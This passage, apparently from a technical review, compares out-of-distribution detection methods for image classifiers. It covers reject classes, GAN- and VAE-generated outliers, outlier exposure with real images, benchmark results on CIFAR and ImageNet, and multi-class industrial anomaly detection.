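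Vernekar and colleagues propose adding a "reject" class for outliers, so that a classifier with $n$ classes has $n + 1$ outputs. The classifier may still become extremely confident far from the data, but this is harmless if the reject class's score grows fastest there. Training doesn't guarantee this, but in their experiment the classifier did assign the distant outliers to the reject class. When the training outliers came from the whole square, the reject class and the confidence loss worked about equally well.

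Lee and colleagues had also tested a reject class and found it worse than the confidence loss. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN house numbers as the training outliers, it detected 0.0% of LSUN scenes, compared with 10.5% for the confidence loss. They attribute this to overfitting to the training outliers. Vernekar and colleagues suggest that the generated outliers followed the boundary badly, but this test used real images of house numbers. Their argument can still be adapted, because the house numbers do not surround the CIFAR-10 data either.

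### Outliers from a conditional VAE

The follow-up paper, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019), replaces the GAN with a conditional VAE, which receives a class label along with each image. The VAE's decoder defines a curved surface close to the in-distribution data, and the method creates outliers both on and off this surface.

To make an outlier off the surface, it moves a training image $x$ a short distance in a perpendicular direction:

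$$\tilde{x} = x + r v$$

Here $v$ is a random direction of length 1, perpendicular to the surface at that point, and $r$ is a random number between 0.1 and 1. To choose $v$, the method uses the decoder's derivatives to find which directions run along the surface. To make an outlier on the surface, it fits a Gaussian distribution to the codes of each class, finds the ellipsoid that contains 95% of them, and decodes random points on the ellipsoid's surface.

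In the earlier example of points on the line $y = x$ between (1, 1) and (3, 3), moving (2, 2) half a unit off the line gives an outlier at about (2.35, 1.65). The outliers on the line would lie near (1, 1) and (3, 3).

Each off-surface outlier starts from a training image, so the outliers are spread around the whole dataset. They can't cover every direction, because an MNIST image has 784 pixels and its code has eight numbers, which leaves 776 directions perpendicular to the surface. Vernekar and colleagues found that a few outliers were enough in practice.

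They trained a classifier with a reject class on both kinds of outlier and compared it with MSP and with Lee and colleagues' method. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| ID data | OOD data | MSP AUROC | Lee and colleagues AUROC | Vernekar and colleagues AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 93.6% | 93.0% | 99.6% |
| MNIST, digits 0–4 | MNIST, digits 5–9 | 94.2% | 92.9% | 93.8% |
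| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 70.6% | 67.0% | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Handwritten letters | 62.3% | 61.1% | 97.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, first 5 classes | Fashion-MNIST, other 5 classes | 80.1% | 89.5% | 92.5% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the new method gained more than 25 points when the outliers were digits or letters, while Lee and colleagues' method did slightly worse than plain MSP. The new method gained less when the outliers were held-out classes from the same dataset, and it didn't beat MSP on held-out digits.

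Vernekar and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that their outliers cover the boundary better. That is plausible, but they changed the outliers and added a reject class at the same time, so the improvement could come from either change or both. They also used some real outliers to choose settings, including handwritten letters for the Fashion-MNIST experiments, so the 97.9% is probably an overestimate. They tested only on small greyscale images and left CIFAR and ImageNet to future work.

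### Searching for the classifier's mistakes

In Lee and colleagues' method, the generator makes images that the classifier already classifies with low confidence, so the classifier may learn little from them. In *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, Sricharan and Srivastava (2018) instead train the generator to make images that differ from the training data but still get a confident prediction. The classifier is then trained to be less confident on these images. Yoon and colleagues' normalised autoencoder is trained in a similar way, by finding outliers that it reconstructs well and raising their reconstruction error.

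The terms of the loss are almost the same as before, but the generator now maximises its part:

$$\max_G \; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{P_G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_\theta(y \mid x) \,\Vert\, \mathcal{U})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{P_G}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

The first term rewards images on which the classifier is confident. It uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which can't exceed $\log K$ for $K$ classes, so the generator can't increase it without limit. The second term rewards images that the discriminator classifies as fake. Unlike Lee and colleagues' loss, this loss has no term that makes the generated images resemble the ID data.

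When trained on handwritten characters, this generator produced clear fragments of characters, while Lee and colleagues' generator produced whole ones. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the average AUROC over SVHN, ImageNet and LSUN was about 12% higher than with Lee and colleagues' method. With handwritten characters as ID and clothing as OOD, the classifier did nearly as well as one trained with real pictures of clothing as outliers.

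This design may also make the samples more varied, because as the classifier corrects its mistakes, the generator has to produce samples that cause new ones. Sricharan and Srivastava did not measure how much of the boundary their samples cover.

### Keeping the generated outliers apart

Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris (2021), in *Tail of Distribution GAN (TailGAN)*, use an actual density model in place of the classifier's confidence. They first train a GAN that also estimates the density $p_g(x)$ of the normal data. They then train a second generator $T$, starting from the weights of the first, to minimise the average of

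$$p_g(T(z)) + w_d \min_j \lVert T(z) - x_j \rVert + w_e\, p_g(T(z)) \log p_g(T(z)) + w_s \frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert}{\lVert T(z) - T(z') \rVert}$$

The first term pushes the samples out of dense areas, and the second pulls them back towards the nearest training image $x_j$. The third spreads the samples out. The last penalises mode collapse using the ratio of the distance between two codes, $z$ and $z'$, to the distance between the images they produce. If two codes are 2 units apart, the ratio is 20 when their images are 0.1 units apart and 0.5 when the images are 4 units apart.

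TailGAN scores test images by density and distance rather than training a classifier, so its results don't show whether a classifier would learn more from these samples. For CIFAR-10, Dionelis and colleagues report losses instead of AUROC, with an average distance term of 218 for CIFAR-10, 516 for CIFAR-100 and 771 for SVHN. These averages are in the right order, but they don't show how often TailGAN would confuse individual ID and OOD images.

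To prevent collapse, *Cascade Watchdog* (Amigo and Bui) bases each generated outlier on a different training image and requires it to lie a set distance away. The GAN still collapsed if this distance was too large. A second classifier, trained on the generated outliers, checks the inputs that an autoencoder has accepted. With MNIST as ID and Fashion-MNIST as OOD, the autoencoder missed 653 pictures of clothing. The second classifier caught 40% of these on average with no false alarms, or 77% with a false alarm rate of 3%.

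### Surrounding each class separately

*UQGAN* (Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann, 2022) makes separate outliers for each class. Its classifier has an independent yes-or-no output for every class instead of a softmax, so all the outputs can be "no" at once. The generator takes a class label and produces a code, which a pretrained autoencoder turns into an image. If the label is "cat", the image should look almost like a cat, and it is used only to train the "cat" output towards "no". It doesn't matter if the image looks like a dog, because the "dog" output isn't trained on it.

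An extra penalty spreads the generated codes around each class. For two generated codes that form an angle $\alpha$ at the code of a real image, it adds $-\ln(\alpha/\pi)$ to the loss. This is 0 when the two codes are on directly opposite sides of the real one and 2.3 when they are 18° apart.

Oberdiek and colleagues trained on half the classes of each dataset and used the other half, along with several other datasets, as OOD data. They also reran GEN, an earlier method that likewise trains a GAN on an autoencoder's codes, and Lee and colleagues' method with its recommended settings. The last column adds dropout, averaging 50 predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. All figures are AUROC.

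| ID data | MSP | Lee and colleagues | GEN | UQGAN | UQGAN with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 classes | 97.1% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 classes | 72.5% | 73.3% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes | 67.7% | 68.7% | 77.4% | 80.1% | 80.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 100 classes | 61.5% | 60.0% | 84.7% | 79.3% | 95.0% |

In this rerun, Lee and colleagues' method was within two points of MSP on every dataset, a much smaller difference than in their own paper. UQGAN did far better on the photographs. It also classified the five CIFAR-10 classes more accurately than an ordinary classifier did, at 87.3% against 82.4%. But UQGAN had an advantage, because Oberdiek and colleagues studied the effect of its settings on the same OOD datasets.

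Most of UQGAN's improvement over MSP on CIFAR-10 comes from SVHN, which supplies 26,032 of the roughly 61,000 OOD images. UQGAN raised the AUROC on SVHN from 71.0% to 98.5%, which accounts for nearly 12 of the 14 points gained overall. On LSUN, the AUROC rose only from 72.8% to 76.5%. On the five held-out CIFAR-10 classes, the version with dropout reached 71.3%, against 64.5% for MSP. These results contradict the paper's statement that the gains are especially large on OOD data similar to the training data.

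GEN also reached 98.4% on SVHN, so the autoencoder may explain much of the gain there. Autoencoders tend to produce images with little fine detail, and the classifier may have learned to reject such images, which would help more with SVHN's house numbers than with photographs of scenes.

The classifier did much worse when its negative examples were only generated images or only real images of other classes, so both kinds helped. Changing the size of the generator made little or no difference. The best code size was one at which the autoencoder's reconstructions looked good, so the quality of the decoder seems to have mattered more than the capacity of the GAN. More recent methods have moved away from GANs. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) creates outliers among a classifier's internal features, and *GOOD* (2025) uses a classifier to guide a diffusion model towards outliers.

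## How do GAN-made outliers compare with real ones?

In a direct comparison from 2018, real outliers improved detection far more than GAN-made ones. Hendrycks and colleagues compared their method with that of Lee and colleagues in the paper that introduced outlier exposure. Both methods penalise a classifier for being confident about outliers, so the main difference is where the outliers come from.

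### The 2018 comparison

Hendrycks and colleagues used Lee and colleagues' public code to train an ordinary classifier and a second one alongside a GAN. They then trained the second classifier further on real photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images. All three versions used the same Wide ResNet architecture.

They kept the code's default settings and tested a single network on every OOD dataset. Lee and colleagues had tuned a new network for each one.

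| ID data | Measure | MSP | GAN outliers | GAN outliers, then real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |

The GAN raised the AUROC by about two points on each dataset, and real outliers added about eight more. On CIFAR-10, the GAN also made false alarms (measured by FPR95) more common. AUROC can improve while FPR95 gets worse because AUROC averages over all outliers, while FPR95 depends mostly on the hardest ones.

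Oberdiek and colleagues also found little benefit from the GAN in a later rerun, so much of the larger improvement reported in the original paper may have come from tuning on the test outliers.

The comparison doesn't include a network of the same kind trained only on real outliers, so it doesn't show whether the GAN contributed anything. In their main experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues used a narrower Wide ResNet and no GAN. Outlier exposure reached 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on CIFAR-100 in those experiments, so the GAN was not necessary.

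The GAN comparison left out Tiny ImageNet, Places365 (photographs of 365 kinds of scene) and text because DCGANs, the GANs of the time, could not reliably generate such varied images, or text. Training with real outliers required no generator, and it raised the AUROC from 64.9% to 92.2% on Tiny ImageNet and from 66.5% to 90.6% on Places365. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, with Wikipedia sentences as the training outliers, the AUROC rose from 82.7% to 97.7%.

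### What makes a set of outliers useful

Real photographs can be more varied than GAN images, as well as more realistic. A GAN trained on CIFAR-10 learns only from CIFAR-10, while a large collection from the web exposes the classifier to thousands of things that CIFAR-10 doesn't contain. Other experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that this variety matters a lot.

Hendrycks and colleagues first tried a much easier way to make outliers, adding noise to ID images. The classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and became no better at detecting new kinds of outlier. Corrupted copies had worked for Hendrycks and Gimpel's abnormality module on speech and handwritten digits, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that noise did not generalise when the ID data were more complex.

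To test the effect of outlier variety, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. They report AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve. Random scores would give an AUPR of about 17%, because one in six test images was an outlier.

| Training outliers | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| None (MSP) | 59.2% |
| 10 classes from CIFAR-100 | 78.5% |
| 30 classes | 85.1% |
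| 50 classes | 85.3% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 90.5% |

Going from 10 to 30 classes helped a lot, but adding more barely made a difference. Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so more classes would also mean more images unless the researchers equalized the totals, which they don't mention doing. But the number of images alone can't explain the improvement, because training a CIFAR-100 classifier with all of CIFAR-10 as outliers (50,000 images in only ten classes) hardly improved on the baseline. With 80 Million Tiny Images as the source, 50,000 images were enough for nearly the full benefit.

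A detector for house numbers improved after training on ordinary photographs, even at spotting emojis, although Lee and colleagues had argued that training outliers should lie close to the ID data. For text, however, making the outliers more like the ID data helped significantly, because otherwise the network could use easy cues to separate the two. Giving extra weight to the most difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest test images but made detection of noise slightly worse.

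Real outliers also help generative detectors. PixelCNN++ predicts each pixel from the earlier ones, and so assigns every image a probability. After training on CIFAR-10, it assigned higher probabilities to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, and the AUROC was 15.8%. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC to 75.8%. Over eight OOD datasets, the average rose from 65.8% to 83.7%, still well below the 97.8% that a classifier reached on the same datasets after outlier exposure.

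### Problems with real outliers

Outlier exposure barely improved the detection of some near-OOD data. It raised the AUROC only from 75.4% to 75.7% with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD. It raised the AUROC from 61.5% to 63.1% with Places365 as ID and 69 other kinds of scene as OOD, even though the training outliers came from a collection with about 22,000 classes.

A builder also can't know in advance which outliers a detector will meet. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) argues that a finite collection of outliers is unlikely to cover the whole boundary of the ID data. In its experiments, outlier exposure raised more false alarms when the outliers were fewer or less varied. Its proposed method combines real and artificial outliers. It changes the pixels of some real ones in small steps to make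 the classifier more confident, then trains the classifier to be unsure about the altered images. Sricharan and Srivastava's generator is also meant to produce images that get undeserved confidence, but it doesn't start from real outliers.

The outlier collection can also contain images that belong to the ID classes. Removing images that also appear in the ID datasets, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, would still leave other photographs of dogs or trucks. Checking a large collection by hand takes a lot of work.

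In *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, Fukuda and Aizawa (2024) measured the effect by mixing ID images into the outliers. The table gives the AUROC of ordinary outlier exposure with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset.

| Share of the outlier set that was really OOD | SVHN | Textures | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.9% | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| 10% | 97.0% | 92.5% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 95.6% |

With 5% real outliers, the results are close to those Hendrycks and colleagues reported for plain MSP, so most of the benefit is lost. With 50%, the results are about as good as those Hendrycks and colleagues got with their own outlier set. Contamination therefore seems to be a serious problem only when ID images make up most of the collection, which could happen if someone gathered unlabelled images from a system already in use, where most inputs are ordinary.

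Fukuda and Aizawa reduce the harm by limiting the penalty for confidence. The usual penalty averages $-\log p$ over the classes, which is very large when a class has a probability near zero. A confident prediction on an ID image gives nearly every class such a probability, so the mislabelled images strongly influence training. Their method replaces $-\log p$ with the first few terms of its Taylor series around $p = 1$. For a class with probability 0.001, the full penalty is 6.9, but the first two terms total only 1.5. With 5% real outliers, this raised the AUROC on Textures from 87.4% to 95.0%.

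Outlier exposure failed more severely in an earlier benchmark, *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which used the whole Tiny ImageNet training set as outliers, although some of that set's classes overlap with CIFAR's. With CIFAR-10 as ID, outlier exposure scored 76.4% on near-OOD images, while MSP scored 86.9%. On CIFAR-100, its classification accuracy was 51.4%, compared with 77.1% for an ordinary classifier.

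Contamination probably doesn't explain all of this. About 12% of Tiny ImageNet's test images show CIFAR-10 classes, and if the training set is similar, Fukuda and Aizawa's results suggest the overlap should have done little harm. Yang and colleagues acknowledge they had not tuned the method for this outlier set, which may have mattered more.

### Scores on a common benchmark

The next version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), compared about 40 methods on cleaner data, with no classes shared among the training, validation and test outliers. For CIFAR, the training outliers came from 597 ImageNet classes that appear in neither CIFAR nor Tiny ImageNet. For ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, they came from the other 800 classes.

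Four methods in the benchmark train on real outliers: outlier exposure, MCD, UDG and MixOE. The others don't, but Zhang and colleagues used a small set of validation outliers to choose settings and decide which version of a trained network to keep. The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC, averaged over three training runs of a ResNet-18 classifier.

| Method | Trains on | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far |
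|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | ID data | 88.0% / 90.7% | 80.3% / 77.8% | 83.3% / 90.1% |
| Energy score | ID data | 87.6% / 91.2% | 80.9% / 79.8% | 82.5% / 90.9% |
| VOS | ID data and synthetic outliers | 87.7% / 90.8% | 80.9% / 81.3% | 82.5% / 91.0% |
| OpenGAN | ID data and GAN samples | 53.7% / 54.6% | 66.0% / 67.9% | 59.8% / 73.2% |
| Outlier exposure | ID data and real outliers | 94.8% / 96.0% | 88.3% / 81.4% | 84.8% / 89.0% |

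OpenGAN, which uses a GAN's discriminator to judge a classifier's features, did much worse than plain MSP on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it was barely better than chance, and its far-OOD result had a standard deviation of 15.5 points over the three runs. Zhang and colleagues name the original OpenGAN paper as one of several that trained or tuned on the test outliers. In their benchmark, OpenGAN had validation outliers from different classes, and these evidently weren't enough. They tested no other GAN detector, so the comparison leaves out Lee and colleagues' method.

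VOS is the closest substitute in the table for Lee and colleagues' method. It also trains a classifier on synthetic outliers, but creates them among the classifier's internal features, without a GAN. VOS is designed to improve the energy score, which combines all the class scores of an ordinary classifier, so the energy score is the best baseline for it. The synthetic outliers made almost no difference compared with that baseline, except for a gain of 1.6 points on far-OOD images with CIFAR-100 as ID.

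Real outliers helped most on near-OOD images, but the choice of test data favoured them. With CIFAR-100 as ID, training with real outliers gave a near-OOD AUROC of 88.3%, averaged over CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues point out that the training outliers resemble Tiny ImageNet, since both come from ImageNet. If the AUROC on CIFAR-10 stayed close to the 75.7% that Hendrycks and colleagues had measured, the AUROC on Tiny ImageNet must have been nearly 100%. The average would then be weak evidence of how well the detector handles outliers unlike those used in training.

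On far-OOD images, methods that train without real outliers did better than outlier exposure. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm, which rescales a classifier's class scores to a fixed length, reached 96.7%. On ImageNet-200, ASH, which removes and simplifies some of an ordinary classifier's internal activations, reached 93.9%, and NPOS, a later relative of VOS that also trains on synthetic outliers, reached 94.5%. Training on real outliers can also make results worse. UDG scored 74.3% on near-OOD images for ImageNet-200, nine points below MSP, and its classification accuracy was 68%, compared with 86% for an ordinary classifier.

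Zhang and colleagues left out reconstruction detectors and other purely generative methods because they had not been shown to work at the scale of ImageNet and were generally less competitive. The 2022 version of the benchmark did include one reconstruction detector, DRÆM, which uses no class labels and relies on a second network to compare an image with its reconstruction.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far |
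|---|---|---|
| DRÆM | 77.3% / 83.3% | 72.7% / 85.4% |
| MSP | 86.9% / 89.6% | 80.1% / 77.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.5% / 92.8% | 79.9% / 82.2% |

The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance from an input's features to those of similar training images. DRÆM did worse than both classifier-based scores on three of the four tests, but better than both on far-OOD images with CIFAR-100 as ID. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences are not reliable.

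### Newer detectors

Diffusion models have since made generative detectors more competitive, though mainly on far-OOD data. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) compares a dozen earlier generative detectors with a new one, which combines a diffusion model's reconstruction error with a measure of how strongly the model's internal features react to small changes in the input. The comparison leaves out classifier-based scores, but Hendrycks and colleagues tested some of the same dataset pairs, so the AUROCs can be roughly compared. DDPM-OOD relies on a diffusion model's reconstructions alone, while *EigenScore* (2025) uses the model's uncertainty about the clean image.

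| ID data | OOD data | MSP | Outlier exposure | DDPM-OOD | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9% | 93.3% | 61.8% | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 75.7% | 46.2% | 64.2% | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 91.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 81.0% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 71.4% | 86.9% | 87.0% | 66.1% | 83.9% |

On house numbers, DUO and DDPM-OOD beat MSP and came close to or slightly exceeded outlier exposure, without using class labels or real outliers. On the near-OOD pairs, reconstruction alone did very badly. DUO only matched MSP, the simplest classifier-based score, with CIFAR-10 as ID, and scored about ten points lower than MSP with CIFAR-100 as ID. Javid and colleagues tested on 500 ID and 500 OOD images per pair, too few for differences of a point or less to be meaningful.

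Researchers have also applied generative detectors, including DisCoPatch, to ImageNet since Zhang and colleagues' remark about scale. DUO averaged 88.2% with 64×64-pixel ImageNet images as the in-distribution data, though the only outliers were house numbers and textures.

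## Why does detection get worse on diverse data at limited scale?

Diverse training data can cause opposite faults in GANs and autoencoders. A GAN may never learn to produce some kinds of in-distribution input, so a detector that uses the GAN as a reference wrongly flags those inputs as outliers. An autoencoder may learn to reconstruct almost any input, including outliers, so the detector misses them. Methods that train on artificial outliers also need those outliers to cover a larger boundary around the data.

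"Limited scale" here means few training examples of each kind of input, a small model, or little computation. Diverse datasets often have fewer examples of each kind. CIFAR-100, for example, has 500 training images per class, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000.

### The cost of missing kinds

Suppose that 8% of ID inputs are of kinds the generator can't produce, and that their scores are distributed like those of outliers. Suppose also, generously, that every other ID input scores below every outlier. A threshold that catches a share $t$ of the outliers then also flags a share $t$ of the missing kinds, and no other ID inputs. The overall false alarm rate is $0.08t$, so keeping it at 5% requires

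$$t = \frac{0.05}{0.08} = 62.5\%$$

The detector misses 37.5% of the outliers, although it is perfect on 92% of the ID data. Its AUROC is still 0.92 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 96%, which would look excellent in a paper. The same calculation for other shares gives:

| ID inputs of missing kinds | AUROC | FPR95 | Outliers caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99% | 1.9% | 100% |
| 8% | 96% | 7.6% | 62.5% |
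| 20% | 90% | 19% | 25% |
| 50% | 75% | 47.5% | 10% |

Someone with no outliers to test the detector on would probably not notice the problem, because a threshold set on held-out ID data still gives the intended 5% false alarm rate overall, and the damage appears only as missed outliers. The false alarms are also spread very unevenly. In the 8% example, they all fall on the missing kinds, and the detector flags 62.5% of those inputs.

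The result depends on how the missing kinds are assumed to score. If they scored higher than every outlier, a detector limited to 5% false alarms would catch no outliers, whereas they would do no harm if they scored lower than every outlier. A dog of a missing breed is probably closer to the dogs the generator produces than a house number is, so missing kinds should hurt near-OOD detection most.

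### What GANs leave out

One way to measure coverage is to train a classifier only on generated images and test it on real ones. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, did this with BigGAN-deep, one of the best GANs of the time. They replaced every ImageNet training image with a generated image of the same class. The classifier's accuracy on real photographs fell from 73.1% to 42.7%, and it misclassified every photograph in four classes: balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas.

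Accuracy could be low because the generated images lacked variety or because they were unrealistic. Truncation, which avoids extreme values of the generator's random input, helps separate these explanations because it makes images more realistic but less varied. With the strongest truncation, accuracy fell to 5.1%, although the images scored slightly better than real photographs on the Inception Score, a common measure of quality. A lack of variety can therefore make generated data nearly useless even when each image looks good.

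The Fréchet inception distance (FID) did not reliably indicate coverage either. VQ-VAE-2, a type of variational autoencoder, had a much worse FID than BigGAN-deep (38 against 12), but a classifier trained on its samples reached 54.8% accuracy. When Ravuri and Vinyals trained a classifier on VQ-VAE-2's reconstructions of real photographs, accuracy rose to 69.9%, close to the result with the photographs themselves. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct many images that it would not generate, so kinds of image missing from a model's samples should be less of a problem for a detector that reconstructs inputs than for one that searches a GAN.

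GANs also did better on less diverse data. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on BigGAN samples reached 71.9% accuracy, compared with 92.6% when trained on real images, a smaller drop than on ImageNet. *How good is my GAN?* (2018) used a similar test on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and reported that GAN image quality fell significantly as the datasets became more complex. These datasets also differ in image size and number of images per class, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

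An earlier workaround was to train each GAN on fewer classes. *Conditional Image Synthesis With Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (2016) divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes among 100 GANs, which made training much more stable. Even then, only 84.7% of the classes had samples about as varied as the real images.

Much of this limit came from the scale and design of the models. In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) trained a single GAN on all 1,000 classes and reached an FID of 2.18. The best BigGAN-deep setting in Ravuri and Vinyals' tests had 7.42, though FIDs from different papers are only roughly comparable. The newer GAN's generator works in the compressed code of a variational autoencoder, and both its networks are transformers. Simply enlarging them made training unstable and left the generator's early layers underused. Hyun and colleagues fixed this by also training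 the generator's intermediate outputs and adjusting the learning rate to the network's width. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) also reports that better supervision of intermediate outputs makes transformer GANs competitive, although for years GANs had often scaled less well than diffusion models.

These results show that one GAN can now produce good images of very diverse data, but a GAN with a low FID may still miss some kinds of image in that data. ImageNet also has more than a million training images, many more than most builders of a specialised detector will have.

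### Training a GAN on few images

With few images, the discriminator memorises the training set. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of a large collection of faces. Training began the same way for every subset, but the FID eventually stopped improving and began to rise, and this happened sooner with less data. By then the discriminator could separate its training images from the generated ones so easily that its feedback no longer helped the generator. With fewer than about 30,000 images, the generated faces were generally poor in quality and variety.

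As the discriminator overfit, it also began to score held-out real images more like generated ones. This would harm a detector that uses the discriminator's output as its score, because new ID images would look fake. A smaller discriminator did not prevent overfitting and generally made the results worse.

Karras and colleagues' remedy, adaptive discriminator augmentation, applies random distortions such as flips, rotations and colour changes to both real and generated images before they reach the discriminator. It applies them more often when the discriminator shows signs of overfitting. The generator can still learn to make undistorted images if each distortion is skipped often enough. For example, if most real faces reach the discriminator upright and a few are rotated, the generator can match this mixture only by producing upright faces.

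| Training data | FID without augmentation | FID with augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,336 faces from works of art | 57.3 | 18.2 |
| 1,944 images of breast tissue | 97.7 | 15.7 |
| About 5,000 dogs | 19.4 | 7.4 |
| About 5,000 cats | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| About 5,000 wild animals | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, using class labels | 7.0 | 3.5 |

Further tuning lowered the FID on CIFAR-10 to 2.42. The previous record was 5.59. Karras and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 is a limited-data benchmark, even though it has 50,000 images. CIFAR-100 is presumably even more limited.

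The three animal datasets are about the same size, but the FID without augmentation was far worse for dogs, so the number of images doesn't determine the result by itself. The number of species doesn't predict it well either, since the wild animals had the best FID.

Karras and colleagues found that with 2,000 faces, this method's augmentations were not powerful enough and the FID eventually began to rise. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) therefore slightly overstates the result when it says that overfitting no longer occurred with the method even on small datasets.

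### More boundary to surround

A generator that makes training outliers has a different problem, because more classes usually mean more boundary to cover. Vernekar and colleagues' MNIST experiments had 776 off-surface directions. Placing one outlier on each side of a class in every direction would take 1,552 outliers per class, or 15,520 for ten classes and 155,200 for a hundred. This count is rough because neighbouring classes share some of their boundary and a classifier may need far fewer outliers, as theirs did.

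A GAN can produce any number of samples, but it is hard to make them varied enough. Vernekar and colleagues tested Lee and colleagues' method on two classes of points on opposite parts of a sphere and again found the gaps they had seen in two dimensions.

More classes also make it easier for the generator to lower its loss with images that lie between two classes. Ten classes have 45 pairs and a hundred classes have 4,950, so the generator could produce many different in-between images without reaching the outer boundary. This argument is plausible, but we can't tell from it how much detection would worsen in practice.

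### One model for many products

Industrial inspection tests the effect of diversity better, because researchers can change how many kinds of product a model must learn without changing the test images. The MVTec-AD dataset contains photographs of 15 types of object and material, such as screws, pills and carpet. A detector trains on undamaged examples and must flag defects. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) compared detectors trained separately on each type with detectors trained on all 15 types together.

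| Detector | Main idea | One model per type, AUROC | One model for all types, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRÆM | Repairs artificial defects | 98.0% | 88.1% |
| CutPaste | Learns to spot pasted patches | 96.1% | 77.5% |
| PaDiM | Models the distribution of pretrained features | 95.5% | 84.2% |
| UniAD | Reconstructs pretrained features | 96.6% | 96.5% |

The difficulty of the outliers and the number of examples per type stayed the same, so neither can explain the drops. The true drops may be smaller, though, because the separate scores for the first three detectors come from earlier papers, while You and colleagues got the combined scores by running the public code themselves. PaDiM doesn't reconstruct anything and still lost 11 points, so the drop isn't specific to reconstruction.

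You and colleagues also trained a simple network to reconstruct pretrained features. Compared with learning each type separately, learning all the types together lowered its reconstruction error but made its detection much worse. If the network had failed to learn some types, its error would have risen instead. It reconstructed ID images very well, but it had also learned to reconstruct the defects. You and colleagues argue that copying the input is easier than learning the joint distribution of 15 products. This fits the earlier account of mixtures of normal classes.

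Their own detector, UniAD, makes copying harder in three ways:

- Each layer of the decoder uses a learned "query" to decide which input features to combine. The query reflects normal data, so it is less suited to copying a defect.
- The network can't use a patch or its close neighbours to reconstruct that patch.
- Training adds noise to the features, and the network must recover the clean version.

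With all 15 types, a version with no query scored 69.5%. Adding one query raised the score to 87.6%, using a query in every decoder layer raised it to 95.0%, and the full method reached 96.5%. Adding layers to the full model made no difference, so network size probably did not limit its score.

*Toward Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2024) combined the 15 product types in MVTec-AD with two other datasets to make 30 types. Its detector's AUROC fell by 1.8 points on the original MVTec-AD test and by 3.3 points on VisA, one of the added datasets. On MVTec-AD alone, giving UniAD the product labels raised its AUROC from 96.5% to as much as 97.9%.

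Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-IAD Variety*, used many more types of product, 160 in all, with about 125 training images for each. They trained every detector on all the types at once, and also on random subsets of 30, 60 and 100. The table gives AUROC.

| Detector | 30 types | 60 types | 100 types | 160 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 78.5% | 71.6% | 70.2% | 67.5% |
| Dinomaly | 91.4% | 89.7% | 87.9% | 85.4% |
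| LGC | 84.1% | 82.7% | 82.4% | 81.0% |
| AnomalyCLIP, not trained on these products | 68.6% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 69.3% |

The test images change with the number of product types, so the larger sets could be harder. AnomalyCLIP offers a check because it relies on a large pretrained model of images and text and never trains on these products. Its score hardly changed, which suggests that the added types were no harder on average, so most of the drop in the other rows probably comes from learning more types at once. LGC, which uses information about the product types during training, lost only 3.1 points.

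These results have some limitations. Another detector, MambaAD, fell from 87.4% to 72.5% as the number of types rose to 100, then recovered to 81.7% with all 160. For the detector CFLOW, the paper gives identical results for 60 and 100 types on all seven measures, which looks like a copying error. Wang and colleagues trained Dinomaly for 50,000 steps. If they used this number for every subset, each product type got about five times as much training in the set of 30 as in the full set, so part of Dinomaly's drop could come from limited computation.

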